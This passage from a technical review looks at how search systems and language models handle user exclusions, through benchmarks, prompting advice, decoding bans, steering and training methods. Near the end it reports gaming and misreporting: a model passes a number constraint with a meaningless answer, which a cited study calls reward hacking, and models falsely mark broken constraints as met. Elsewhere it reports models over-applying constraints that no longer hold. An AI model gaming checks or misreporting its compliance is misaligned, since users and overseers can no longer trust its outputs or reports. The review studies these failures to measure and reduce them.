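*ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 3,452 searches such as "What other sci-fi movies (besides Avengers: Endgame) were released in 2019?" Each search has one document the user wants and one they have excluded. Most of the early systems ranked the wanted document above the excluded one in only 51% to 68% of searches, compared with 50% for random ordering.

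Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, ran the same searches with four newer *embedding models*, which turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and rank documents by similarity. They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each query without the exclusion, which allows a paired comparison. The table shows how often each document appeared in the top five results:

| Embedding model | Excluded document, exclusion stated | Excluded document, exclusion cut | Wanted document, exclusion stated | Wanted document, exclusion cut |
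|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 87.9% | 30.1% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 88.6% | 34.6% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 72.8% | 27.2% | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 73.6% | 32.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |

Stating the exclusion more than doubled the chance of getting the excluded document, probably because the name in the query makes documents about it seem more relevant and the models give too little weight to words such as "without". The rewriting may have changed other wording too, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

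A test of audio search avoids that problem. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) compared queries such as "male speech without a female voice" with the same queries cut off before "without". Adding the exclusion again made the results worse in all four models listed. In one version of Omni-Embed-Audio, the score for ranking the excluded clip below the wanted one fell from 55.2 to 22.5.

Kim and colleagues then lowered each document's score according to its similarity to the excluded subject. With the strongest penalty, the excluded document appeared in the top five in 3% to 4% of searches, but the wanted one appeared in only 78% to 83%. A test that counted only lapses would have favoured this setting, so a test has to measure usefulness as well.

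NevIR is a related test that uses pairs of nearly identical passages, which usually differ by a negation, and two queries for each pair. A different passage is correct for each query, and the system gets credit only if it ranks the passages correctly for both. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs (*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, 2025). A system that ignores negation and always prefers the same passage in a pair does worse, because it gets one query right and the other wrong. It scores 50% on single queries but 0% on pairs.

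In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods on NevIR. They started with a ranking that combined the scores of three search systems, then had a second model reorder the top 20 passages.

| Method | Single queries correct | Both queries in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Combined search scores | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| Reordered by BGE, a model built for ranking | 69.8% | 43.4% |
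| Reordered by Qwen3-14B, a language model | 77.4% | 59.0% |

These scores are not comparable with other published NevIR results, because the passages were ranked among the rest of each system's search results. Still, they show how much better a model can do when it reads the query and passage together. Qwen3-14B failed mostly by giving both passages the same grade, usually the highest. It did this for 27% of queries, which accounted for 61% of the remaining failures.

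Bian and colleagues also show that ordering two passages correctly is not enough. One method they trained only on such pairs got 56.6% of single queries right, slightly more than the combined scores. But it moved the correct passage from an average position of about 4th to about 92nd, where few users would find it. A more important problem for exclusions is that the wanted document can come first and the excluded one second, so the order is correct but the user still sees what they excluded. Counting how often the excluded document reaches the top few results is therefore a better measure.

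NevIR is also less relevant to exclusions than ExcluIR. Its queries test whether a system notices which passage contains a negation, not whether it leaves out something the user doesn't want. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) classified 225 of NevIR's pairs and found that only 79 negate a whole sentence, as "not" usually does. Others use prefixes such as "un-" or imply a negation, and 31 seem to contain no negation.

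### Measuring over-exclusion

A model that avoids every library for tables will never violate a "no pandas" instruction, but it will also avoid libraries the user allows. A test can detect this only if it includes cases where the restriction doesn't apply.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) used this approach in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* for constraints that a situation implies. In a well-known example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. They wrote 100 scenarios of this kind and paired each with a version that kept the tempting detail but removed the hidden constraint, which made the other answer correct.

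For each scenario s, they multiplied the model's accuracy with the constraint, A(s), by its accuracy without it, R(s). The paired score is the average of these products:

paired score = (1/N) × Σ A(s) × R(s), where N is the number of scenarios.

A model that always acts as if the constraint applies has an A of 1 and an R of 0. Its average accuracy is 50%, but its paired score is 0. A model that guesses between two answers scores about 0.25. The table shows five of the 14 models tested:

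| Model | Accuracy with the constraint | Accuracy without it | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 88.3% | 83.5% | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 79.2% | 0.634 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 87.2% | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 0.523 |
| Llama-4 | 79.2% | 50.5% | 0.342 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 did equally well when the constraint applied, but Opus was much more likely to keep applying it after it was removed. Seven of the 14 models clearly shared this bias. GPT-OSS-120B had the opposite bias and often missed constraints that did apply. Llama-4's paired score is lower than 0.40, the product of its two average accuracies. It therefore tended to fail without the constraint in scenarios where it succeeded with it, as we would expect if it often gave the same answer to both versions.

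Li and colleagues then tested ten of the models with four prompts meant to help them notice hidden constraints, such as one asking them to list an action's preconditions. On average, these prompts raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points when the constraint applied and lowered it by 42 to 48 points when it didn't. The models mentioned the constraint in most of their answers, whether or not it was relevant, and usually acted on it. A test with only the original scenarios, where the constraint applied, would have shown a small improvement and missed the large drop in accuracy.

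The exact size of this harm is uncertain. In a related experiment on longer reasoning, the study lists an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible, so at least one of its figures is wrong. A single model also judged all the answers.

These constraints come from the situation, not from a user's ban, so the results don't show how often models over-exclude after "no pandas". The same design would work for testing that, though. One version could forbid pandas everywhere, and another could forbid it only in the importer and then ask for a change to charts that already use it. In the second version, a model that rewrites the charts without pandas has applied the exclusion too broadly.

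### A test for options rejected during advice

Existing tests mostly leave out a very common situation, in which the assistant repeats a suggestion the user rejected earlier in the conversation. IFEval puts its bans in the first message. SEQUOR uses long conversations, but its constraints mostly concern the form of an answer. DriftBench includes banned moves, but they are set in the brief, before the model has proposed anything. In Zhu's test, users cancel requests midway, but the scripts contain no earlier answers from the assistant. In one version of IFBench, the user responds to an answer, but only by asking the model to rewrite it under a new constraint.

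A better test could use ordinary advice. For example, a user who sleeps badly asks for help, and the assistant suggests several things, including melatonin. The user replies, the conversation moves on to related subjects, and then the user asks for a plan for the coming week. Asking for a plan is better than asking "What else could I try?", which would discourage the model from repeating any earlier suggestion and so hide what it would suggest by default.

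Each conversation would have four versions:

| What the user writes after the first suggestion | What this version measures |
|---|---|
| "I've tried melatonin. Please don't suggest it again." | The lapse rate |
| A remark of similar length about something else | How often melatonin returns by default |
| "I read an article about melatonin last night." | The effect of naming it without excluding it |
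| The exclusion, followed later by "My doctor now wants me to take melatonin, so put it in the plan." | Whether the model still excludes it after the user has changed their mind |

The assistant's earlier turns should be the same in every version, so that differences between them can't affect the result. Another set of conversations could replace melatonin in the first answer with a different suggestion. If lapses then become less common, the model was probably copying from its own earlier advice. Varying the number of turns between the exclusion and the final request, for instance using 0, 5 and 20, would show whether lapses become more common as that number grows.

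The test should cover perhaps 200 conversations on different subjects, with several answers to each version of a conversation. It should use only suggestions that the model often makes by default, say in at least 30% of plans. The researcher should choose these suggestions from one set of answers and measure their default rate in another, because suggestions chosen for a high count will tend to appear less often the next time.

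A lapse would include recommending melatonin, listing it as an option or recommending a product that contains it under another name. Confirming that the plan leaves melatonin out would not count as a lapse, and neither would openly explaining a good reason to reconsider. A program could find the relevant names, a judge model could classify how the answer uses them, and people could check a sample. Raters who don't know which version they are reading should also score each plan's usefulness and note whether plans under the exclusion avoid remedies the user never ruled out.

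The researcher could report a paired score like the one Li and colleagues used. For each conversation, the researcher would multiply the share of plans that omit melatonin while the exclusion holds by the share that include it after the user asks for it again. If these shares were 94% and 70%, the score would be about 0.66. A model that always suggests melatonin would score 0, and so would one that never suggests it again.

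## Wording, blocking and checking at the time of use

Users and developers who can't retrain a model can still reword an exclusion, block the excluded option or reject answers that include it. Whether rewording helps depends on why the model reintroduces the option. Blocking and checking can work whatever the cause, but only if a program or a judge can recognise the excluded option.

### What the companies advise

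Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude models up to Fable 5.2, advises users to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". This advice concerns formatting. The guide's own sample prompts also contain many prohibitions, such as "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points."

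An OpenAI help article advises against *just* saying what to avoid. Its example is a customer-service prompt that forbids the agent to ask for a username or password. The improved version keeps that restriction and adds an alternative, referring the customer to a help page. To reduce stock phrases, however, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests a prompt with only a ban, which tells the model to avoid a list of words such as "delve" and "leverage".

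Google's *Prompt design strategies* accepts both kinds of instruction but says that examples to follow work better than examples to avoid. It illustrates the weaker approach with "Don't end haikus with a question", followed by a haiku that ends with one. Such an example gives the model text to copy, so the advice fits the evidence on contextual entrainment. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may drop negative constraints that come too early in a complex request, and recommends putting them at the end. It also warns that a broad ban such as "do not infer" can stop the model from doing simple arithmetic, a form of over-exclusion. It suggests instead telling the model to calculate and deduce from the supplied text, and forbidding only outside information.

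These suggestions address different causes of lapses. Offering an alternative could help when the model has a strong default, because the model no longer has to find an alternative itself. If the alternative makes the ban unnecessary, the user can leave out the excluded name and avoid priming the model with it. Moving the exclusion to the end puts it closer to the answer.

Anthropic also recommends giving reasons. A user who excludes ellipses, for example, could explain that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A reason can help the model judge what an exclusion covers, such as whether "no pandas" also rules out Modin.

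Other instructions may also conflict with the exclusion. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in project files, and strongly recommends checking those files. If one says to use pandas, the user may need to state which instruction takes priority.

The guides give no figures for how much any of this reduces lapses.

### Testing positive and negative wording

In October 2026, *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* tested whether negative wording makes an instruction harder to follow. The researchers gave 13 models 100 short questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, using a program to count the words. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose recorded answers averaged two to four words whatever the target.

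| Wording | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

The last wording scored 20.5 percentage points below the first, but two of the other negative wordings did about as well as the positive one. The researchers then varied the positive wording with nine of the models. A slightly longer version lowered the score by 6.7 points, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which moves the number to the end, lowered it by 18.2. The "avoid" wording lowered it by 21.1 points with the same nine models, so a positive sentence can do almost as badly.

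The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when the number moved to the end, but was 83.0% with the "avoid" wording. GPT-5.5's score barely changed when the number moved, but fell from 58.3% to 42.0% with "avoid". Negative wording may therefore affect only some models.

A familiar phrase may also help. Across the word-count experiments, every alternative that kept the words "exactly N words" scored within 7 points of the plain instruction, while every other alternative scored more than 8 points below it.

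In another task, models had to use a given keyword exactly once, and compliance fell from 77.4% with positive wording to 44.3% with "avoid" wording. They mostly failed by leaving the keyword out, as if the instruction had banned it, a mistake that would be harmless to someone who wanted the word gone. When models had to produce only JSON, a structured data format, compliance was higher with "avoid" wording (20.6%) than with positive wording (13.1%). Nearly all of that gain came from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% to 55%.

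None of these tasks excludes an option by naming it, as "no pandas" does. For example, "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" names the number the user wants, so priming should help the model to comply.

*StateWise* tests more directly how naming unwanted things affects a model. In its conversations, users added and withdrew rules, mostly about formatting, and in two versions the software gave Llama 3.1 8B an accurate list of the rules. When the list contained only rules still in force, the model followed 14.8% of the withdrawn ones, about the same as with the conversation alone (13.0%). When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the model followed 38.0% of them. A withdrawn rule such as "write in capitals" is itself an instruction, so a model may be more likely to act on it than on the name of an excluded library, and larger models may handle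 the heading better. Still, the result is a good reason to leave out anything the model doesn't need.

A positive replacement also needs the right scope. "Use only the standard library" excludes pandas but also NumPy. "Use `csv`" doesn't rule out pandas elsewhere in the program, and naming a replacement didn't prevent the use of `urllib` in Tang's experiment. When no positive phrase has the right scope, it seems best to state the exclusion once, add the preferred alternative and put both near the request.

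### How a decoding ban works

A decoding ban doesn't rely on the model to interpret an instruction. Before the system picks each token, it sets the logits of all banned tokens to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those tokens have no chance of appearing. Each permitted token j then has the probability

p′_j = p_j / (1 − P_B),

where p_j is its original probability and P_B is the total probability of the banned tokens. Suppose that after `import` the model gives `pandas` a probability of 0.6, `csv` 0.2 and `modin` 0.02. Banning `pandas` raises `csv` to 0.5 and `modin` to 0.05. The ban makes a disguised variant more likely by the same factor as a good alternative.

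The harder part is deciding which tokens to ban, because a word can have several forms and each form can consist of several tokens. *Don't Say It!*, the July 2026 study of the game Taboo, tried two methods. The first makes a fixed list before the model starts writing. It finds each forbidden word's dictionary form and its stem, the part that related words share. It then bans every token that begins with the stem or dictionary form, and every token that either of them begins with. A ban on "pandas" would therefore also block "p", "pa" and "pan" if the vocabulary has them as tokens.

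On one card, the forbidden list for an Italian exclamation of surprise included the phrase "per la miseria". The program treated "per" and "la", which mean "for" and "the", as forbidden words and banned 2,171 tokens, including "larghezza" ("width"). It banned an average of 469 tokens per card, from a vocabulary of 262,145.

The second method blocks a word only after the model has written it:

1. The model writes freely until it completes a word.
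2. The program finds the word's stem and compares it with the forbidden stems.
3. If they match, the program deletes the word and returns to the position of its first token.
4. It bans that token at that position, and the model continues from there.

The ban at that position has to stay because the models in the study always picked the most probable token, so without it they would write the same word again. The method can still block allowed words, but only at that position. If "pandas" began with the token "pan", the model couldn't write "panel" there but could write it anywhere else.

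Both methods need control over how the system picks tokens. A developer running an open model has this, but someone using a chat app normally doesn't.

### Prompting, bans and steering compared

The Taboo study compared these bans with ordinary prompting and with *feature steering*, which changes the model's internal state as it writes. Each of the 194 Italian cards lists a target word and several forbidden words, and the models had to describe the target in at most 30 words.

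The steering relied on a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks an internal state down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. For each forbidden word, the researchers ran Gemma 3 4B on the Italian for "The forbidden word is", followed by the word, and found the feature that responded most strongly. They then averaged the directions of these features into a vector d and changed the state h at each step to

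h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × d,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets how far to move away from the forbidden concepts. The steered model's prompt never mentioned the forbidden words.

The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules of the game:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing forbidden | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
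| Prompting | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Ban with a fixed list | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Ban with backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Feature steering | 55.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

The bans eliminated almost all the forbidden words. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target word, which loses the game although the prompt didn't forbid it. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 17.5% of its descriptions under either ban, compared with 3.1% under prompting. These failures also explain why prompting beat both bans when the model could reason first. Reasoning improved prompting more than the bans. With the fixed list, it helped mainly by making the model less likely to write the target word.

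Steering worked better than doing nothing but far worse than asking the model to avoid the words. Forbidden or related words still appeared in about 43% of the steered descriptions. Steering also disrupted the model's writing in general. Among the steered descriptions that people read, 45% switched out of Italian, compared with 6% of those written under a ban.

### Whether people could guess the word

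A description has to let people guess the target as well as avoid the forbidden words. Eight people tried to guess words from the models' descriptions. They succeeded in 24 of 63 guesses (38.1%) for descriptions written under a ban, 9 of 29 (31.0%) for those written with steering and 15 of 64 (23.4%) for those written with prompting. These samples are small, so the differences could be due to chance. People did much better with clues from other people, guessing the word from 85% of the carefully written clues and 95% of the spontaneous ones.

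In most cases, judge models also guessed the target somewhat more easily from descriptions written under bans than from those written under instructions. When Gemma judged its own descriptions, the target's first token was among its ten most likely guesses for 11.3% of those written under instructions, about 17% of those written under either ban, and 24.7% of those written with nothing forbidden. The researchers suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes too cautious and gives too little information, while a blocked model finds a more precise paraphrase. If so, instructions lead models to leave out some permitted information that they would include under a ban.

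A description that contains the target word is easy to guess, which may have raised gpt-oss-20b's scores under the bans. This can't explain Gemma's improvement with the fixed list, because Gemma wrote the target word as rarely with the list as under prompting. The steered descriptions scored 21.1% with Gemma as judge, perhaps because so many of them contained forbidden words, which tend to be the best clues.

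Blocking words doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. Under such a ban, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, such as a tear.

### What a ban can't recognise

A ban blocks only listed strings, so it misses anything the user would object to that goes by another name. A list based on "pandas" doesn't cover Modin, and a list of Italian words doesn't cover their English translations. Adding entries helps only with variants someone has thought of.

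Some exclusions have no fixed wording. A user who sleeps badly might write "Don't tell me to give up coffee." The assistant could ignore this by suggesting "switch to herbal tea after lunch", which contains neither "coffee" nor "give up". Banning "tea" would block many harmless sentences and still miss "have your last espresso before noon".

A ban also blocks legitimate mentions. If the word "pandas" were banned, the assistant couldn't confirm that a program avoids the library or warn that a file needs it. In a coding assistant, the ban should therefore apply only to the code, and the software has to lift it if the user changes their mind.

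A ban also doesn't remove the default that made the word likely. The model may be well into a pandas-style program when it reaches the blocked word and has to use the next most likely one instead. Adding an instruction to the ban should help, because the model can then plan a different program from the start.

If only a few options are acceptable, it is safer to list them than to name the excluded ones. For classification tasks, Anthropic suggests giving the model a field that accepts only valid labels. A developer could use the same method to make a coding assistant choose between `csv` and Polars before it writes anything. The prompt then doesn't need to mention pandas, and the assistant can't select pandas or any other unlisted library, such as Modin.

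When the exclusion concerns an action, the developer can remove the tool that performs it. Anthropic provides an instruction telling Claude never to send payments, but notes that the instruction guides Claude without enforcing anything. If an assistant must never pay, Anthropic recommends giving it a tool that can only request payments, and none that can move money. Shin's file-checking experiment supports this approach, since compliance rose sharply once the tools for the shortcut were removed.

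### Checking the answer and retrying

Software can check the finished answer instead of controlling each token, and ask for another if the answer reintroduces an excluded option. A program can check for "no pandas", but the coffee example needs a judge model.

The model can also check its own work. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria before it finishes, except with Claude Opus 5, which already does so and may check too much. Another option is to have the model draft, review and revise its answer in three separate calls, so that the developer can inspect each step.

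A model checks its own answers less reliably than a separate program does. In Kruthof's experiments, models marked constraints as met when they had broken them. Small models may also follow rules less well when asked to keep track of them. In *StateWise*, Llama 3.1 8B followed 79% of the active rules in ordinary conversations, but 59% when it had to write out the current rules before each answer. Its lists were correct 0.3% of the time.

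Retrying seems effective if the attempts are independent. If each answer has a lapse with probability p, all k attempts have one with probability p^k. When p is 0.3, three attempts would all have lapses only 2.7% of the time.

But lapse rates vary between requests. Suppose a quarter of requests lead to a lapse 90% of the time and the rest only 10% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the chance that all three attempts fail is

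0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 18%.

Retries help least with the requests that most need them, which are those where the default is strongest.

Leaving failed attempts in the context makes the model more likely to repeat them. Gumaan cites an analysis of software-repair tasks in which assuming that attempts were independent overstated the success rate within three tries by 17.4 percentage points. Replacing a draft that used an excluded option with a short description of the problem, such as "the last version used a library the user excluded", should prevent repetition better than leaving the draft in or deleting it, as with Gumaan's failed calls.

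The checker's mistakes also limit what retrying can achieve. Suppose it catches a share r of lapses and wrongly rejects a share f of good answers. If the software keeps trying until an answer passes, and the attempts are independent, the share of delivered answers with a lapse is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With p at 0.3, r at 0.8 and f at 0.05, this is about 8%, and allowing more attempts won't reduce it. The lapses that get through will tend to be the kinds the checker can't detect. If it checks only for pandas, retrying makes Modin more likely, just as a decoding ban does.

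Software can sometimes repair an answer without asking the model to try again. Anthropic suggests automatically removing an occasional unwanted introduction. A program can also replace em dashes with commas, although this would also alter quotations and might leave some sentences ungrammatical. But deleting `import pandas as pd` would break the code.

The software also needs to limit the number of attempts, because sometimes no working answer can pass the check, for example when only pandas can load the user's file. Once the attempts run out, the assistant should ask the user what to do.

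## Training models to respect exclusions

Rewording, blocking and checking leave the model itself unchanged, but developers can also train a model to respect exclusions more reliably. Ordinary training might not already achieve this because example answers mostly show a model what to write, not what to leave out, or because a grader may not notice that an answer contains something it shouldn't. The evidence for the second explanation is somewhat stronger.

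### What ordinary training teaches about exclusions

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a good answer. If the request says "no pandas" and the answer uses `csv`, nothing in the example shows that leaving out pandas matters, because the same answer would suit a request with no exclusion. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making `csv` more likely after `import` also makes `pandas` less likely.

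Fine-tuning on examples that leave something out can teach a model to avoid it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write recipes for 900 dishes, then used a program to replace garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with fixed substitutes, such as olive oil for butter. After fine-tuning on the edited recipes, the model left out all five ingredients for about 90% of new dishes, compared with 4% before, although no training prompt had mentioned a restriction. However, the model learned to avoid the same five ingredients every time, whereas a user can exclude anything and may want the exclusion to apply only in some cases.

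Training data also tends to contain more requirements than bans. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counted the checkable constraints in about 5,000 prompts from VerInstruct, a training set for instruction following. About 31% of the constraints required particular text, and 8% forbade particular text. The count does not show whether this imbalance causes models to reintroduce excluded options.

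The evidence on graders is more direct. In *IF-RewardBench*, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an average F1 score of 0.91 for constraints that an answer met and 0.68 for those it broke. Human judges showed a similar gap (0.92 and 0.74), partly because fewer constraints were broken than met. *Reward models*, which developers train specifically to score answers, did much worse. None had a rank correlation above 0.2 with the correct ordering of answers, compared with about 0.76 for people.

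*CompliBench* (2026) tested reward models on long customer-service conversations. The best model approved only about 60% of the turns that followed the company's guidelines and caught about 50% of violations. It would therefore approve compliant turns only slightly more often than violations, so training on its scores would barely discourage violations.

The judges in *SEQUOR* were better at recognising violations than compliance, but the violating answers were deliberately generated by models, so the violations may have been unusually obvious. The form of the question may also matter. In *TriggerBench* (2026), a test of whether models act on earlier instructions at the right moment, the judge answers whether the model did a particular thing, and "yes" counts as a failure. This avoids asking the judge to confirm that something is absent. A developer could likewise ask a judge "Does this plan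 recommend melatonin?" and reward the model when the answer is "no".

### Direct Principle Feedback

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained models to avoid any subject forbidden in the prompt. They call the forbidden subject the *pink elephant* and the preferred alternative the *grey elephant*. In their example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities must not mention American ones.

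They built the training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 suggested everyday topics and about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. The researchers removed unsuitable ones.
2. An open model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned a conversation that moved from the grey elephant to the pink one. It then wrote the conversation, in which the chatbot's last reply mentioned the pink elephant.
3. The same model criticised that last reply and rewrote it to remove the pink elephant and return to the grey one.
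4. A program discarded conversations in which the chatbot mentioned the pink elephant too early, never mentioned it, or still mentioned it after the rewrite.

This produced 162,000 conversations, each with a bad and a good version of the last reply. Similar methods ask a model or a person to rank several answers. Direct Principle Feedback skips the ranking by assuming the rewritten reply is better.

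The researchers then trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

L = −E[log σ(β × (log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))))].

Here x is the conversation, including the ban, y⁺ is the rewritten reply, and y⁻ is the original one. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. σ is the logistic function, and E is the average over all pairs. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

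At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the rewritten reply by 1 and lowers that of the original by 3, a difference of 4. With β at 0.5, the value Castricato and colleagues used, the loss falls to −log σ(2), or about 0.13. It would fall by the same amount if the two log-probabilities dropped by 1 and 5. DPO can therefore make the rewritten reply less likely too, as long as the log-probability of the original falls further. This may be why DPO produced so many answers of the wrong type when researchers used it on negated questions.

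Castricato and colleagues tested two versions of OpenHermes, an open chat model, on conversations about new pairs of subjects. The table shows how often each model mentioned the pink elephant:

| Model | No ban | Ban | Share of mentions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% | −9% |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained | 34% | 17% | 50% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% | 0% |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained | 34% | 15% | 56% |
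| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% | 61% |

Before training, telling either OpenHermes model not to mention the pink elephant had no clear effect. After training, the instruction removed about half of the mentions, nearly as many as with GPT-4. The trained models still mentioned the pink elephant in 34% of replies when they weren't told to avoid it, so they had learned to do so only when asked. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

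The remaining 15% to 17% may overstate the failures, because the judge, GPT-4, counted any direct or indirect mention. The researchers praise as graceful one reply in which the chatbot says it isn't an expert in photography and offers advice on still-life painting instead. A strict reading of the judge's instructions would count that as a mention.

The test was also narrow, because the same process generated the training data and the test conversations, and the prompt always supplied a replacement. The results therefore don't show whether a model would avoid pandas if a user had written only "no pandas" eight turns earlier. Castricato and colleagues leave bans on whole categories, or on several things at once, to future work.

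At about the same time, *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) used similar pairs of original and revised answers to teach a model one lasting piece of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The method, C3PO, applies DPO to prompts where the feedback is relevant. It also fine-tunes the model on its own earlier answers to unrelated prompts and to "near-scope" prompts, which resemble the relevant ones but aren't covered by the feedback. When the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone, one near-scope prompt is a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for processing language. Training with C3PO made models follow feedback about as well as putting it in the prompt did, and reduced overgeneralisation by 30%.

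### Lowering a word's probability everywhere

*Unlikelihood training* directly penalises a model for giving probability to unwanted tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. At each position t, the penalty is

L_t = −Σ log(1 − p(c | x_<t)),

where the sum runs over a chosen set of unwanted tokens c, and x_<t is the text so far. If the model gives one unwanted token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 2.3. At 0.1 it is about 0.11. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss for predicting the correct token.

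The effect depends on when a token counts as unwanted. Welleck and colleagues chose tokens that had already appeared in the text, so the set of unwanted tokens changed with the context. A developer could similarly add `pandas` to the set only when the prompt excludes it. If `pandas` is always in the set, the model may learn to avoid the library even for users who want it.

Agarwal's recipes show how this can happen with other training methods. Besides fine-tuning, Agarwal used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each recipe's score was the share of the five ingredients it left out, or zero if the recipe was empty or too short.

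| Training | Leaves out all five in its own cooking | Names at least one as a chef's usual ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on edited recipes | 90% | 36% |
| GRPO, rewarding avoidance | 92% | 14% |
| GRPO, rewarding avoidance only in its own cooking | 3% | 91% |

After the first kind of GRPO training, the model seldom named the ingredients even when asked what a professional chef would put in the traditional dish. The reward didn't encourage it to keep using the words where they belonged. Agarwal then rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients when asked what it would use and for including them when asked what a chef would use. The model went back to including them nearly everywhere instead of learning the difference.

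That failure occurred in small training runs on one model, where the only cue was whether the question said "you" or "a chef". An explicit ban is a much clearer cue, which may explain why the OpenHermes models learned to avoid a subject only when asked to. But those models also had far more training data and a different training method, so the comparison can't show whether the clearer cue made the difference. The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models suggests that rewarded habits can spread in larger models too.

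### Rewarding constraints that a program can check

Much of the later work rewards a model for satisfying constraints that a program can check. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from a public dataset and added up to six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval and their own IFTrain. A program checks each answer against every constraint, and GRPO uses a weighted sum of the results as the reward.

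This method was applied to an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open chat model. IFEval measures how well the model follows constraints seen in training, and IFBench measures how well it follows new ones. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to assess the general quality of answers.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
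| Reward for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The skill carries over to new constraints, but the training lowers the quality of the answers. To limit this loss, Pyatkin and colleagues also used a reward model. An answer that satisfied a constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench.

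Reinforcement learning also worked better than DPO on the same prompts. Starting from the same model, GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7%. The gap was much smaller on IFBench, where GRPO reached 30.6% and DPO reached 29.3%.

These results don't show whether the skill carries over to exclusions, since IFBench never forbids a specified word. In another experiment, the researchers left categories of constraints out of training. Removing the keyword category, which includes forbidden words, was among the changes that lowered IFEval scores most. Training on other constraints is therefore probably a poor substitute for training on keywords, though the experiment didn't test forbidden and required words separately.

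*VerIF* (2025) extends the reward to constraints that need judgement by combining programs with a judge model. Its full version scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the programs and 74.7% without the judge. A similar system could check for excluded options by using a program for imports and a judge model for recommendations in the text.

The loss of quality has persisted in newer models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without a constraint, the model answered a question with a full explanation that judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When it also had to include exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2 for quality.

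Across three small models, two of them trained both with and without reasoning, the constraint reward raised average accuracy on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered average quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The proposed alternative, CALIF, raised accuracy only to 34.6% but kept quality at 4.6.

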